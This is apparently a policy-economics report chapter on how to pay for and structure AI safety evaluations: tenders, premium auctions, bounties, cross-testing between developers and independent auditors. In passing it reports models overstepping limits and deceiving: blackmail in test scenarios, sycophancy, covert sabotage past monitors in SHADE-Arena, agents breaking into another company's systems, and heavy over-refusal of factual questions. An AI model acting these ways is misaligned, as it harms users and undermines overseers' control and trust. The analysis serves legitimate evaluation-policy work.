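Broadband is also far easier to check than an evaluation. The FCC has a common dataset of every location where a company could install a fixed connection, and companies must certify each year which ones they have reached. An inspector can visit an address and measure the speed, and a missing connection is obvious. But a careless evaluator can deliver a complete report on time, so a tender for evaluations could have few defaults and still produce worse work than the broadband auction did.

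### When a bidder's own model is under test

The European and British contracts described above went to outside organisations, and the Commission's notice sought "third-party contractors". Neither tender divided evaluation duties among AI developers. A tender that did so would have to deal with bidders who care about the result.

A developer might be able to evaluate its own model carefully at a cost of 8 units. If a pass is worth 30 to it, and it thinks that running the test itself would raise its chance of passing by 20 percentage points, that advantage is worth 6. It would therefore do the work for as little as 2, underbidding even the careless evaluator at 3. A developer whose model would certainly pass a fair test gains no such advantage and would ask for the full 8. The tender therefore tends to give the job to the developer that would gain most from hiding its model's problems.

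The simplest remedy is to bar developers from bidding to test their own models. That isn't enough when the authority is buying a method for everyone, because the winner could still design the method so that it misses its own model's weaknesses. The authority could exclude developers from those tenders too, but it would lose some of the people who know most about the subject.

The authority could instead split the work and let developers bid only for parts that are easy to check. The software in the European tender's sixth lot is a good candidate, because a buyer can run it on models whose abilities are already known and see whether it records their actions correctly. The authority should buy the parts that are harder to check, such as elicitation, from parties whose own models aren't being tested.

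## Rewards and contests for developers

A tender chooses one party before the work begins. An authority can instead let every developer do the work at its own expense and reward the best results afterwards. This is an all-pay contest, because the losers also spend their own money. The authority doesn't need to know in advance which developer is most capable, but it must be able to rank their results.

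### A premium for beating a rival

*Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) presents the most developed proposal of this kind for AI. So far the proposal consists of a mathematical model and simulations.

The regulator first sets a minimum level of compliance, which could mean safety, fairness or anything else it can score. The cost of reaching that level is the threshold price. Each developer decides how much to spend on making its model compliant, and submits the model by a deadline. The paper calls this spending a "bid", but the money goes into improving the model, and the developer can't get it back. The regulator tests the models, allows only those that meet the minimum onto the market, and pairs them at random. The developer of the more compliant model in each pair also receives a premium, such as a tax credit.

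Let *D* be what releasing the model is worth to a developer, *W* what the premium is worth to it, *p* the threshold price and *b* the developer's spending. Its gain is then:

| Result | Gain |
|---|---|
| The model falls short of the minimum | −*b* |
| The model passes but loses to its rival | *D* − *b* |
| The model passes and beats its rival | *D* + *W* − *b* |

Without a premium, a developer that enters will spend exactly the threshold, *p*, because the regulator bars its model if it spends less and it gains nothing by spending more.

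Suppose that release is worth 0.6 to a developer, the premium is worth another 0.2, and the threshold price is 0.4. With a threshold alone, the developer spends 0.4 and makes 0.2. If the premium is added, suppose that this spending gives the developer a 30% chance of beating its rival and winning the premium. If spending another 0.05 would raise that chance to 60%, the increase is worth 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so the developer spends the money. It would not do so if the chance rose only to 50%, because the increase would then be worth 0.04.

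How much each developer spends depends on what it expects the others to do. Bornstein and colleagues look for an equilibrium, which is a spending rule that no developer gains by abandoning while the others follow it. They find that each developer that enters should spend

*b* = *p* + *W* · *F*(*W*) − ∫₀^*W* *F*(*z*) d*z*,

where *F*(*z*) is the probability that a random rival values the premium at *z* or less. What the formula adds to *p* is above zero for any developer that values the premium at all, so everyone who enters goes beyond the minimum.

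Calculating numerical results requires assumptions about the rivals. In one version, the paper assumes that their total values are spread evenly between the threshold price and 1, and that the premium's share of the total is spread evenly between zero and a half. The developer in the example would then spend about 0.461, win 61% of the time, and make about 0.261 on average. It spends more than it would under a bare threshold but is still better off, because someone else pays for the premium.

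For the same reason, the premium attracts some developers that would otherwise stay out. If this developer valued release at only 0.38, it would lose 0.02 by complying with a bare threshold but gain about 0.04 with the premium.

Random pairing makes the reward depend partly on luck. If the two most compliant models are paired, one of them gets no premium, while a mediocre model can win if it is paired with a worse one. Bornstein and colleagues suggest repeating the pairing many times and paying each developer for its share of wins, or paying by rank, so that the developer in the middle gets half the premium.

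### How large the premium has to be

Under the formula, a developer never spends more beyond the threshold than the premium is worth to it. The paper gives the examples of a $10,000 tax credit and a Google model whose release is worth $3 billion. For that model, the credit would buy at most $10,000 of extra safety work.

Faster approval could be worth far more, and it costs the authority little cash. Bornstein and colleagues mention the US Food and Drug Administration's Priority Review for important drugs as an example of this kind of premium. If the Google model earned its $3 billion evenly over a year, until a successor replaced it on a fixed date, releasing it a month earlier would be worth about $250 million.

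This reward works only where developers have to wait for approval. The AI laws described earlier mostly require them to assess and report, so an authority would first have to introduce an approval queue. The reward is worth more when ordinary review is slower, so an authority that sped up its reviews would weaken the incentive. The authority would also have to move the winner forward in the queue without shortening the tests. Otherwise, the reward for a model that looks safe would be less scrutiny, which would attract developers with something to hide.

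### What the reported gains measure

The paper's abstract reports that the auction raises compliance by 20% and participation by 15% compared with a threshold alone. Both figures come from calculations about hypothetical developers that follow the equilibrium rule. Nobody tested whether real developers would behave this way or whether their models would become safer.

Bornstein and colleagues simulated 100,000 contests between two developers, raising or lowering one developer's spending by up to half. That developer gained most at the spending level given by the formula, so the simulation agrees with the mathematics. It did worst when it spent too little, because it then risked having its model barred.

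The paper then calculates how many developers would enter and how much they would spend at different threshold prices. The 15% and 20% figures are roughly the largest differences from a bare threshold. The size of the effect varies a lot. In the version with evenly spread values, the paper's formula gives an average spending increase of about 19% when the threshold price is 0.25, but only about 10% when it is 0.75.

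The formula also counts some developers as rivals even though they would stay out. When the threshold price is 0.4, a developer with a total value of 0.5, half of it premium, would lose about 0.05 by entering. The formula still counts it because its total value is above 0.4. Correcting this would change the figures, but developers that enter would still exceed the minimum.

The 20% is also an increase in spending, which may not make a model 20% safer. The paper's third experiment, on fairness, gives some idea of why. The researchers trained image classifiers to recognise gender, varying a racial minority's share of the training data, and scored them on how much their error rates differed between groups. Raising the minority's share from 10% to 20% improved the score by 4.9 points, while raising it from 40% to 50% improved it by only 1.6. Adding more of the costly data kept improving the score,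 as the theory requires, but the gains were smaller once the data was nearly balanced.

The paper makes two formal assumptions. The first is that compliance costs more the further a developer takes it. The second is that the developer and the regulator test the model on data from the same distribution, so the developer can predict its official score. For a biological uplift study, the authority might prefer to keep its exercise secret so that developers can't fit their models to it. Developers would then predict their scores poorly and be less sure what they were getting for their money.

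The model also requires a single score for each AI system. Bornstein and colleagues say a regulator can combine several measures into one, and they cite the Future of Life Institute's safety index as a practical example. But that index covers subjects ranging from user privacy to planning for catastrophic risks, so a developer could win the premium with excellent privacy protections and a weak record on biology. It would naturally spend its money where each point cost least, just as an evaluator concentrates on the part of its work that determines its pay.

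The theory also assumes that the same spending buys the same compliance for every developer. Real developers differ in skill, and a developer that expects to lose to a much better rival may do only the bare minimum.

### Rewarding the evaluation instead

This auction rewards developers for models that score as safer on the regulator's tests, but it gives nobody a reason to improve the tests. Bornstein and colleagues leave the design of the testing protocol to future work, suggesting only that developers could hand over the model or provide access to it, with audits and the threat of legal action to keep them honest.

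If the regulator instead relied on developers' own reports, the premium would reward carelessness, just as a bonus for clean reports does. If the authority offered the premium as a prize for the best evaluation, whatever the result, a developer testing its own model would still weigh the prize against what a bad result would cost it. In the tender example, careful work cost 5 units more than careless work, and a developer gained another 6 from a flattering test that raised its chance of passing, so careful and honest work costs it 11. If such work raises its chance of winning the prize from 30% to 60%, the prize has to be worth more than 11/0.3, or about 37 units, which exceeds the 30 units that passing the evaluation is worth.

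A prize for a new evaluation method can be smaller, because the authority can judge the entries without testing the developer's own model. At the same odds, a prize of about 17 would cover the 5 units of extra effort. The authority can also learn something about a method by trying it, but, as with a tender, the winning method might miss weaknesses in the winner's own model.

### Bounties and prizes for new methods

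Several organisations have paid for new evaluations in this way, though none directed the money specifically at leading developers. These organisations differed greatly in how they divided the risk between buyer and builder.

The UK's AI Security Institute opened a bounty in November 2024 for tests of what AI systems can do on their own, such as copying themselves across the internet. It asked applicants for a design first, then gave those it selected regular feedback and £2,000 for computing costs while they built the test. The institute expected to pay £100 to £200 per hour of development for a successful test, or £3,000 to £15,000 in all, with more for exceptional work. With two stages, most unsuccessful applicants lose only the time it takes to write a proposal.

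The same bounty covered "agent scaffolding", software that helps a model plan, use tools and recover from errors. AISI wanted this software so that it could test the full extent of models' abilities, so it was offering to pay for part of elicitation. A bounty suits this work because the buyer can compare a model's scores with and without the software.

METR ran a bounty for similar tests of AI agents. In its original call, *Bounty*, METR asked for tasks that would take a professional more than two hours, ideally more than twenty, and that measured real ability rather than a bug or loophole. It then paid $300 for each hour it estimated a professional would need to complete the task, so a twenty-hour task earned $6,000 however long it took to build. This rewards builders for working efficiently, but also gives them a reason to make a task long when a shorter one would be just as informative.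 However, METR set the time estimates itself, based on trial runs.

METR paid out over $100,000, or more than 330 hours' worth of tasks at the basic rate. It also offered contributors public credit and told them it might fast-track them through its hiring process. METR stopped taking submissions in November 2024, about two weeks after the British bounty opened. According to its *Pausing the Bounty*, people could still build tasks as contractors. The bounty evidently didn't end the shortage of long tasks, since METR had only five tasks of 16 hours or more when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026.

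SafeBench was closer to a true all-pay contest. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, offered prizes for new safety benchmarks, with money from the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences. The contest accepted entries from March 2024 to February 2025. The center's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* reports nearly a hundred submissions and eight winners, who shared $250,000. Its *Work overview* lists three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000.

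| Program | Basis of payment | Typical reward | Who bears the cost of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI bounty | Hours of development, if the test meets the criteria | £3,000 to £15,000 | Shared: the institute screens designs and pays £2,000 for computing |
| METR bounty | Hours a professional needs for the task | $6,000 for a twenty-hour task | Mostly the builder |
| SafeBench | Judges' ranking of finished benchmarks | $20,000 or $50,000 | The builder |

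The SafeBench prizes come to a little over $2,500 per entry, less than the bottom of the British range for a single successful task. Building a good benchmark usually takes months, so most entrants must have had reasons other than the prize money. One of the top prizes went to Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark built at Stanford University, according to Stanford Law School's *Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins AI Safety Prize*. Another went to AgentDojo, which tests how well AI agents withstand attacks. Its co-creator Invariant Labs says it had released the benchmark and presented it at a major conference before winning.

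Academic researchers would probably have built much of this anyway in order to publish. A small prize may therefore be enough to attract them, but the sponsor may be paying for work it would have got for free. A leading developer needs academic credit less, and £15,000 is very little compared with what it pays the experts it would assign to the job. Breslav (2023) sketched a scheme that addresses part of this problem by setting bounties in proportion to the cost of training the model, with the developer paying for the evaluation.

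A prize can also reward the wrong quality. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 expert questions for AI models, came from an open call with a $500,000 prize pool. Contributors had a reason to submit questions that stumped the leading models, and reviewers spent at most about five minutes verifying each one. In *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026) cite later audits in which about 29% of the biology and chemistry questions conflicted with published research, and only 26% of the questions checked passed without changes. A question with a wrong answer key looks difficult because correct answers are marked wrong, so a contest for difficult questions also attracts faulty ones. Jin and colleagues blame flat pay for reviewers as well as the prize for contributors. Their own benchmark competes with *Humanity's Last Exam*, but the audits weren't theirs alone and their explanation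 is plausible.

### When a contest beats flat pay

Jin and colleagues tried to give their reviewers better incentives. Under flat pay, a reviewer earns the same for approving a question after a glance as for checking every source. They replaced this with a contest in which two reviewers independently check the same question for a basic wage. The reviewer whose review gets the higher mark also earns a bonus, provided the mark clears a minimum. The minimum is meant to prevent both reviewers from doing poor work and leaving the bonus to chance.

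If care costs a reviewer *c* more than carelessness, and raises its chance of winning by Δ*p*, a bonus of *B* makes care worthwhile when

*B* > *c* / Δ*p*.

If Δ*p* depends on what the other reviewer does, the organiser has to use its smaller value. Jin and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a contest with such a bonus produces reviews at least as good as flat pay does.

Everything depends on how reliable the marks are. Suppose a careful review deserves one point more than a careless one, the marks contain random errors that follow a bell curve, and care costs an extra $10. Leaving the minimum mark aside, the organiser needs the following bonuses:

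| Typical error in a mark (standard deviation) | Chance that a careful review beats a careless one | Gain in winning chance from taking care | Bonus needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 92% | 42 percentage points | $24 |
| 1 point | 76% | 26 | $38 |
| 2 points | 64% | 14 | $72 |
| 5 points | 56% | 6 | $178 |

If the marks were pure noise, no bonus would be large enough to motivate careful reviewing, because effort wouldn't affect who won. A minimum set so high that even careful reviewers almost never reach it also gives them almost no reason to try.

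The new scheme seems to have helped. Jin and colleagues paid reviewers a flat rate in a first phase of about 1,000 submitted questions and used the contest in a later phase. Between the two phases, the share of questions that reviewers sent back or rejected rose from 41% to 58%, and the share of approved questions that failed an audit fell from 8.7% to 3.4%. Cases in which one reviewer caught a flaw that the other missed fell from 49% to 32%, as one would expect if both were working harder.

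The audit result is more convincing than the higher rejection rate, which could just mean that reviewers had become fussier or that the questions had got worse. But the second phase also introduced random audits of 5 to 10% of approved questions, with penalties for both reviewers when the team found a flaw. The threat of an audit, rather than the contest, might explain much of the improvement. Jin and colleagues describe the figures as preliminary and say they can't rule out that changes over time or in who was reviewing affected the results, because they didn't randomly assign reviewers to the two schemes.

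The paper is also unclear about who marks the reviews. It describes the mark as a weighted sum of ratings for factual accuracy, sources, logic and similar qualities, but it has the reviewers rate the questions on those same qualities. If these ratings decided the bonus, it would go to whichever of the two reviewers gave higher ratings. The contest makes sense only if someone else judges the reviews.

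For safety evaluations, that judgment often depends mostly on chance. In the 1,000-model example, careful evaluators report a danger in 8% of their evaluations and careless ones in 2%. If the authority pairs evaluators, gives the prize to the one that finds a danger, and draws lots when both or neither does, taking care raises an evaluator's chance of winning by only 3 percentage points. The prize must therefore be more than 33 times the extra cost of care to make care worthwhile, and the authority pays it every time. If the authority instead withholds the prize when neither evaluator finds a danger, the prize works much like the bonus for findings discussed earlier and has the same drawbacks.

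The authority learns more if both evaluators test the same model. If one finds a danger that a second party can reproduce, the other evaluator's clean report is wrong, and the authority can ask about a specific failure.

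## Developers testing one another's models

In cross-testing, developers run their own evaluations on one another's models. A rival developer has the skills to test a model thoroughly and no incentive to make it look good. The main example so far is an exercise between Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2025. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, but the exercise still shows how cross-testing works and what can go wrong even when both developers seem to be trying to do it well.

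### The exercise of summer 2025

Anthropic and OpenAI each ran evaluations from their own internal work on the other's public models and published the results on 27 August 2025. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models, and a parallel report (OpenAI, 2025) describes OpenAI's tests of Anthropic's models.

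| | Anthropic's tests | OpenAI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Rival models tested | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Subjects | Help with misuse, sycophancy, whistleblowing, self-preservation, evading oversight | Obeying the right instructions, resisting jailbreaks, factual errors, deception |
| Scoring | Mostly by Claude, with some manual review | Mostly by automatic graders, with some manual review |

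Both companies used the API, the connection that paying customers' software uses to reach a model. Each relaxed some of the safety filters outside its models so they wouldn't interfere with the tests. To avoid major misunderstandings, the companies exchanged results before publishing.

Anthropic's main tool was an AI agent that invented scenarios and held long conversations with the model under test. Another copy of Claude then scored the conversations with the tested model's identity hidden. The misuse scores came from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns each and 250 of 80 turns each.

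Bowman and colleagues found no model from OpenAI or Anthropic "egregiously misaligned". OpenAI's o3 did as well as or better than Anthropic's models overall. But GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with clearly harmful requests, such as planning terrorist attacks, when their opening instructions encouraged them to cooperate. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, flattering users or agreeing with them too readily. In scenarios designed to tempt a model into wrongdoing, o3 resorted to blackmail in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%.

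OpenAI found that the Claude models were very good at keeping to their original instructions when a user tried to override them. In one test, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all protected a secret password every time. The Claude models scored lower than o3 and o4-mini against jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. With web browsing switched off, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of factual questions. OpenAI also ran 100 trials of each of 13 scenarios that pressured models to deceive. It found the lowest rates of deception in o3 and Sonnet 4, and almost no difference overall between the two companies' models.

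### Tests built around one's own models

Both reports warn against exact comparisons, because each company knew its own models much better than the other's. Anthropic had built its testing software for Claude, so OpenAI's models had to call tools in an unfamiliar text format. GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with this format in about 6% of conversations. The software also couldn't carry a model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next, which may have handicapped o3 and o4-mini in particular.

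This affected a test called SHADE-Arena, which measures whether a model can carry out a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. The Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's. Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the difference to their own software rather than to OpenAI's models being worse at sabotage. The rival developer had every reason to look hard for the danger, but it still did a poor job of elicitation because it didn't know how to get the best from OpenAI's models.

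The choice of questions can also make a rival's model look safer than it is. OpenAI had collected some of its prompts by attacking its own models until they failed, and then replayed them to Claude. Claude did very well, which OpenAI says is to be expected. OpenAI had also developed almost all of the deception scenarios against its own smaller reasoning models. Claude's roughly equal score on those scenarios is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because scenarios developed against Claude might have elicited more deception.

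Scoring errors made Claude look worse on one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests. In one prompt, a landlord wanted to turn away families and disabled tenants while sounding professional. The automatic grader passed Sonnet 4 for refusing but failed Opus 4 for explaining how to screen tenants lawfully. After reading many such answers, OpenAI concluded that grader errors explained most of the gap between Claude and OpenAI's reasoning models on that test. If nobody had read the answers, OpenAI could have unknowingly published an unfair score.

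It might be better for the model's developer to supply the software and the rival to choose the tests. The developer should have to supply the same setup it uses for its own evaluations, so that it can't hand over a weak one. OpenAI suggests standardising this software and says government institutes are particularly useful here.

The exercise provides only modest evidence that rivals find new problems. OpenAI says Anthropic's findings generally matched its existing research priorities, although some tests covered subjects it had paid less attention to, such as whistleblowing.

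### Plans for another round

OpenAI found the evaluations fairly straightforward to run, but Bowman and colleagues expected such exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing, because they take a lot of organising and often require expertise in unfamiliar models. They thought publishing evaluation tools for anyone to use would be easier to expand.

OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless discussed a formal agreement in 2026, as The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported in September. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, reports that the contract would have been legally binding, would have given each company API access to the other's commercially available models, and would have barred each from keeping the other's data.

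Accounts of what happened next conflict. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, cites a podcast's summary that the companies reached the contract stage and then dropped the deal "for unknown reasons". Rai and Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* describes the negotiations as still under way. All three accounts are second-hand, though Ehsan's fits the original headline better. Neither company appears to have since announced a signed agreement or a second round of tests.

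Some cooperation continues. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said in September that the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. That work may not include testing one another's models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the evaluators OpenAI later signed up to work inside the company were all outside organisations.

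### What a rival gains

A developer that finds a serious flaw in a competitor's model may win some of the competitor's customers. It can also use tests that the competitor hasn't seen and so can't have trained its model to pass. These tests become less useful once the competitor has read the results, so the developer has to keep writing new ones.

A developer testing a rival's model also gains from making a flaw sound worse than it is, and it can do this without lying if it leaves out context. In one of Anthropic's simulations, GPT-4.1 managed a city's water supply during a drought and emailed reporters that the city was sharing the water unfairly. The testing agent had just shown it a file of press contacts, which Bowman and colleagues call a "somewhat gratuitous" move. They disclosed this, but a less scrupulous rival could have left it out.

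A developer can also make a rival's model look worse by choosing which measure to emphasize. Suppose one model refuses 70 of 100 factual questions and gets half of the rest right, while another answers all 100 and gets half right. A competitor of the first model can criticize its 70 refusals, and a competitor of the second can criticize it for making 50 mistakes when the first made only 15.

If a rival exaggerates the problems with a developer's model, the developer can check this fairly easily by rerunning the test, as long as the rival has to provide the prompts and the full conversations. A rival's report that it found no problems is as hard to check as the same report from any other evaluator.

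The 2025 reports show little sign that either company exaggerated the faults of the other's models. Anthropic's researchers praised o3, and OpenAI's researchers corrected scoring errors that had counted against Claude. Honest evaluators would do this, but so might two companies that wanted to stay on good terms.

### When two rivals go easy on each other

Suppose two companies test each other's models in every round, and each could always expose a flaw in the other's model. A company that exposes a flaw gains 3 units in new business, and the other company loses 5. If both expose flaws, each ends up 2 units worse off than if both had kept quiet.

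In a single round, each company does better by exposing the flaw, whatever the other does. But if they expect to test each other again, a company that exposes its rival can expect the rival to do the same in every later round, so it gains 3 now and loses 2 in each round after that.

Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of one unit in the next round. The future losses are then worth

2δ + 2δ² + 2δ³ + … = 2δ / (1 − δ).

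Keeping quiet is worthwhile when this is at least 3, which happens when δ is at least 0.6. The companies don't need to make a deal or even discuss it.

More frequent testing makes this mutual leniency easier to sustain. A company that values money a year from now at 80% of money today has a δ of 0.8 if the rounds are yearly, and about 0.95 if they are quarterly. But if it thinks that each quarterly round has only a 60% chance of taking place, its δ falls to about 0.57, which is too low to sustain leniency. A one-off exercise that may not be repeated, like the one in 2025, is therefore less vulnerable to mutual leniency than a permanent agreement.

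Real companies would probably find it harder to be lenient than this example suggests. Their researchers often want to publish interesting findings, and an employee who knew the company was hiding a rival's dangerous flaw might tell someone.

### Publication, larger groups and random pairing

Publishing the reports helps prevent leniency because other people can compare a clean report with problems they find themselves. But publication doesn't prevent leniency automatically. If the publicity doubles both what a company gains by exposing a flaw and what it loses later, the threshold for δ is still 0.6.

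Suppose that there is a 20% chance each round of someone else finding the flaw, and that the lenient tester then loses 5 units through damage to its reputation. Leniency now costs an average of 1 unit per round. If *k* is this average cost, and it disappears once the companies start testing each other properly, leniency pays only when

2δ / (1 − δ) − 3 ≥ *k* / (1 − δ), or δ ≥ (3 + *k*) / 5.

The threshold rises to 0.8 when *k* is 1, and when *k* is 2 or more, leniency is never worthwhile, however patient the companies are. A tester should therefore have to publish enough detail about its tests for others to judge what it should have found.

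Having more participants also helps if an authority pairs them at random in every round. With four companies, an exposed company meets the one that exposed it in only a third of later rounds, so the average loss from retaliation is 2/3 of a unit per round instead of 2 units.

| Arrangement | Leniency pays when δ is at least |
|---|---|
| Two companies | 0.60 |
| Two companies, with *k* at 1 | 0.80 |
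| Four companies, random pairs, only the exposed company retaliates | 0.82 |
| Six companies, random pairs, only the exposed company retaliates | 0.88 |
| Four or six companies, random pairs, everyone retaliates | 0.60 |

The last row shows that larger groups don't help if the whole industry punishes a company for speaking up. An authority could make it harder to punish the company by arranging the access itself and publishing findings without naming the tester. But an anonymous tester has less to lose by exaggerating, so the authority would have to reproduce each finding before publishing it.

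Random assignment also stops a developer from choosing a tester it expects to be lenient. But if only two or three companies know how to test for biological risks, the authority can draw only from those for such tests, and the same companies may end up testing one another repeatedly.

### Secrets and liability

Cross-testing gives a competitor information that companies normally keep secret. Ehsan, writing for investors, points out that the tester learns where a model's safeguards fail and could use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation. Companies already worry about how rivals use their models. SQ Magazine reports that Anthropic restricted OpenAI's access to Claude around the time of the 2025 exercise for violating Anthropic's terms of service.

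The terms the companies discussed in 2026 would have reduced these risks. A tester with access only to commercial products sees little more than a paying customer does, and the promise not to keep data would forbid copying, although it would be hard to enforce. But testing would begin after release, too late to keep a dangerous model off the market. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) identifies the same potential weakness in the 2025 exercise.

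A rival's warning also creates a written record. If a company releases the model anyway and someone is harmed, the victim can use the record to show that the company knew about the risk. Elon Musk, who suggested similar cross-testing, said that "the liability in that case would be enormous". Ehsan argues that voluntary cross-testing is therefore unstable, because companies that don't take part avoid the record, and that only a rule that applies to every developer would remove this advantage.

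That is plausible, but there is no evidence that liability ended the 2026 talks. Liability also helps, because it gives a developer a strong reason to fix whatever its rival finds.

### What competition law allows

Companies that work with their rivals may also worry about breaking competition law. Felstead, a legal scholar, concludes that cross-testing is probably lawful in the United States.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually treat agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output as illegal regardless of their purpose. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Cross-testing doesn't inherently involve any of the forbidden agreements, and Felstead thinks most safety collaborations would probably survive a challenge.

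A written contract could strengthen the companies' position under antitrust law. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, courts must apply the rule of reason to contracts for joint research and testing. Companies that notify the government of such a venture can also limit any damages to the actual loss, instead of three times that amount. Felstead believes that jointly designing and running tests of models' safeguards would likely qualify under the Act.

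Legal uncertainty may still deter companies from testing one another's models. In December 2024, the federal agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and private companies and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government approves of an arrangement. Felstead suggests new guidelines, or an exemption modelled on a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyber threats. Developers can also ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a specific plan, but the department may decline to answer, and a favourable answer doesn't prevent it from challenging the plan later.

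OpenAI, at least, no longer seems worried about coordinating on safety with Anthropic and Google. Lehane said in September 2026 that the company saw no need for an exemption to do so, according to Digi.no's *OpenAI samarbeider med Anthropic og Google om KI-sikkerhet*.

The law limits what developers can discuss and agree on. They shouldn't exchange prices or planned release dates, though this can be hard to avoid if they test unreleased models. They also can't agree that one will serve businesses and the other consumers. But they can divide up the evaluations, with one company testing for biological risks and another for cyber risks, as long as they don't divide their customers or products in the same way.

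Agreements about what happens after a failed test carry the most legal risk. Felstead considers a scheme in which developers promise to all pause work if any one developer's model fails a test for dangerous abilities. Such a promise restricts output, so a court might find it illegal whatever its purpose. Having each developer sign a separate contract with the same auditor may not solve this, because one company's failure would still halt another's work. However, an independent auditor and objective tests would help the companies argue that a court should apply the rule of reason.

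A developer can lawfully decide on its own to pause after reading a rival's report, and developers can pause together if the law requires it. An industry body can therefore organise the tests with fairly little legal risk, but a government should set any rule that delays a model's release.

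## Handing the duty to outside evaluators

A developer can also pay an organisation that has no AI model of its own to do the evaluation. Such an evaluator doesn't win customers by exposing a flaw, and it has no product that the developer it evaluates could attack in return. But it still needs money and access to the model, and it often gets both from that developer.

### Selection, payment, access and publication

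Someone has to select the evaluator, pay it, and decide what it can see and publish. A developer that gives up control of one of these can still influence the evaluator through the others.

When a developer chooses its evaluator, the evaluator can have a financial reason to avoid a bad report, regardless of who pays the fees. Suppose an evaluator makes a profit of 2 units a year from a developer and would normally keep the work for another five years. If the developer drops it after a bad report, the evaluator loses 10 units. Paying the fees from a central fund wouldn't change that loss if the developer still chose who received them. If an authority instead picked the evaluator at random each year, the evaluator would lose nothing by giving a bad report, even if the developer still paid.

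An evaluator that the authority selected and paid would still learn little if the developer gave it a weakened model or too little time. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three outside researchers who investigated spent six days on site over three visits. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated significantly worse than human researchers'.

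Finally, an evaluator with plenty of time and access still can't warn the public if its contract lets the developer block the report.

*Frontier AI Auditing* grades audits on four levels by how much the auditor has to take on trust. At the first level, which the paper describes as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At the fourth level, they can rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

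The paper also recommends standard terms of engagement, so that a developer can't shop around for a lenient auditor. It recommends compulsory disclosure of financial ties and cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors. Some evaluators already have such rules. Apollo Research, for example, bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from working on evaluations of that company. These rules exclude some of the best-qualified people, because many of them used to work for developers and can't sell their shares immediately.

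### Who could pay

The simplest arrangement is for the tested company to pay, since it has the money and nobody needs to set up a new institution. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites the case of Enron, an energy company whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, ignored signs of fraud while also earning millions from Enron in consulting fees. Many AI evaluators are small, so losing one large client could hurt them even more than it would have hurt Arthur Andersen.

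Anthropic has accepted part of this argument. In September 2026 it hired the consultancy Accenture to evaluate its models and said it would pay for the work directly because the work was urgent. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, the company said that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources".

Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled AI Assessment Fund. Each leading developer would contribute a share of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, for instance 0.05%. They cite spending of $19 billion to $100 billion per company, so each would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million. They compare this with the average audit fee of a large American company. Contributions would grow with the industry's spending, so a developer that spent $200 billion would pay $100 million.

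The fund, rather than the developers, would select and pay the evaluators. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society, and would set the conditions for qualifying as an evaluator. Evaluators would have a protected channel for reporting interference, and no evaluator could stay with the same developer indefinitely.

Rotating evaluators keeps them from getting too close to the developers, but it also loses experience. When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, some results were unreliable because the testers were unfamiliar with the other company's models. A new evaluator could have the same problem each time the fund rotated the work, so it would need to overlap with its predecessor or have good notes.

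The plan also relies on voluntary participation. A developer that expects bad results has the most reason to stay out, so a government would probably have to make the levy compulsory. The contributors shouldn't control the fund, since they share an interest in lenient evaluators. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, convene the founding members and supply the first money, so the nonprofit's independence is especially important.

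An insurer has a more direct interest in accurate evaluations, since it pays when something goes wrong. Combining insurance with inspection has worked before, for steam boilers. After a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865 and killed someone, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association that inspected and insured boilers. The association grew into TÜV, the group of organisations that now inspects cars and many other products in Germany. An AI insurer could similarly offer lower premiums to developers that passed a credible evaluation.

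But the worst AI accidents could cost far more than any insurer would cover. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $50 billion of harm, the developer's policy covers $1 billion, and a careful evaluation would lead to fixes that halve the risk. The evaluation is worth $250 million to society but only $5 million to the insurer. The developer has little reason to make up the difference unless it would be liable for the rest of the harm. Koivula and Tlaie therefore want strong liability laws alongside insurance. *Frontier AI Auditing* also asks governments to decide quickly whether insurers may exclude AI risks from their policies, and to require explicit cover from developers that sell to the state.

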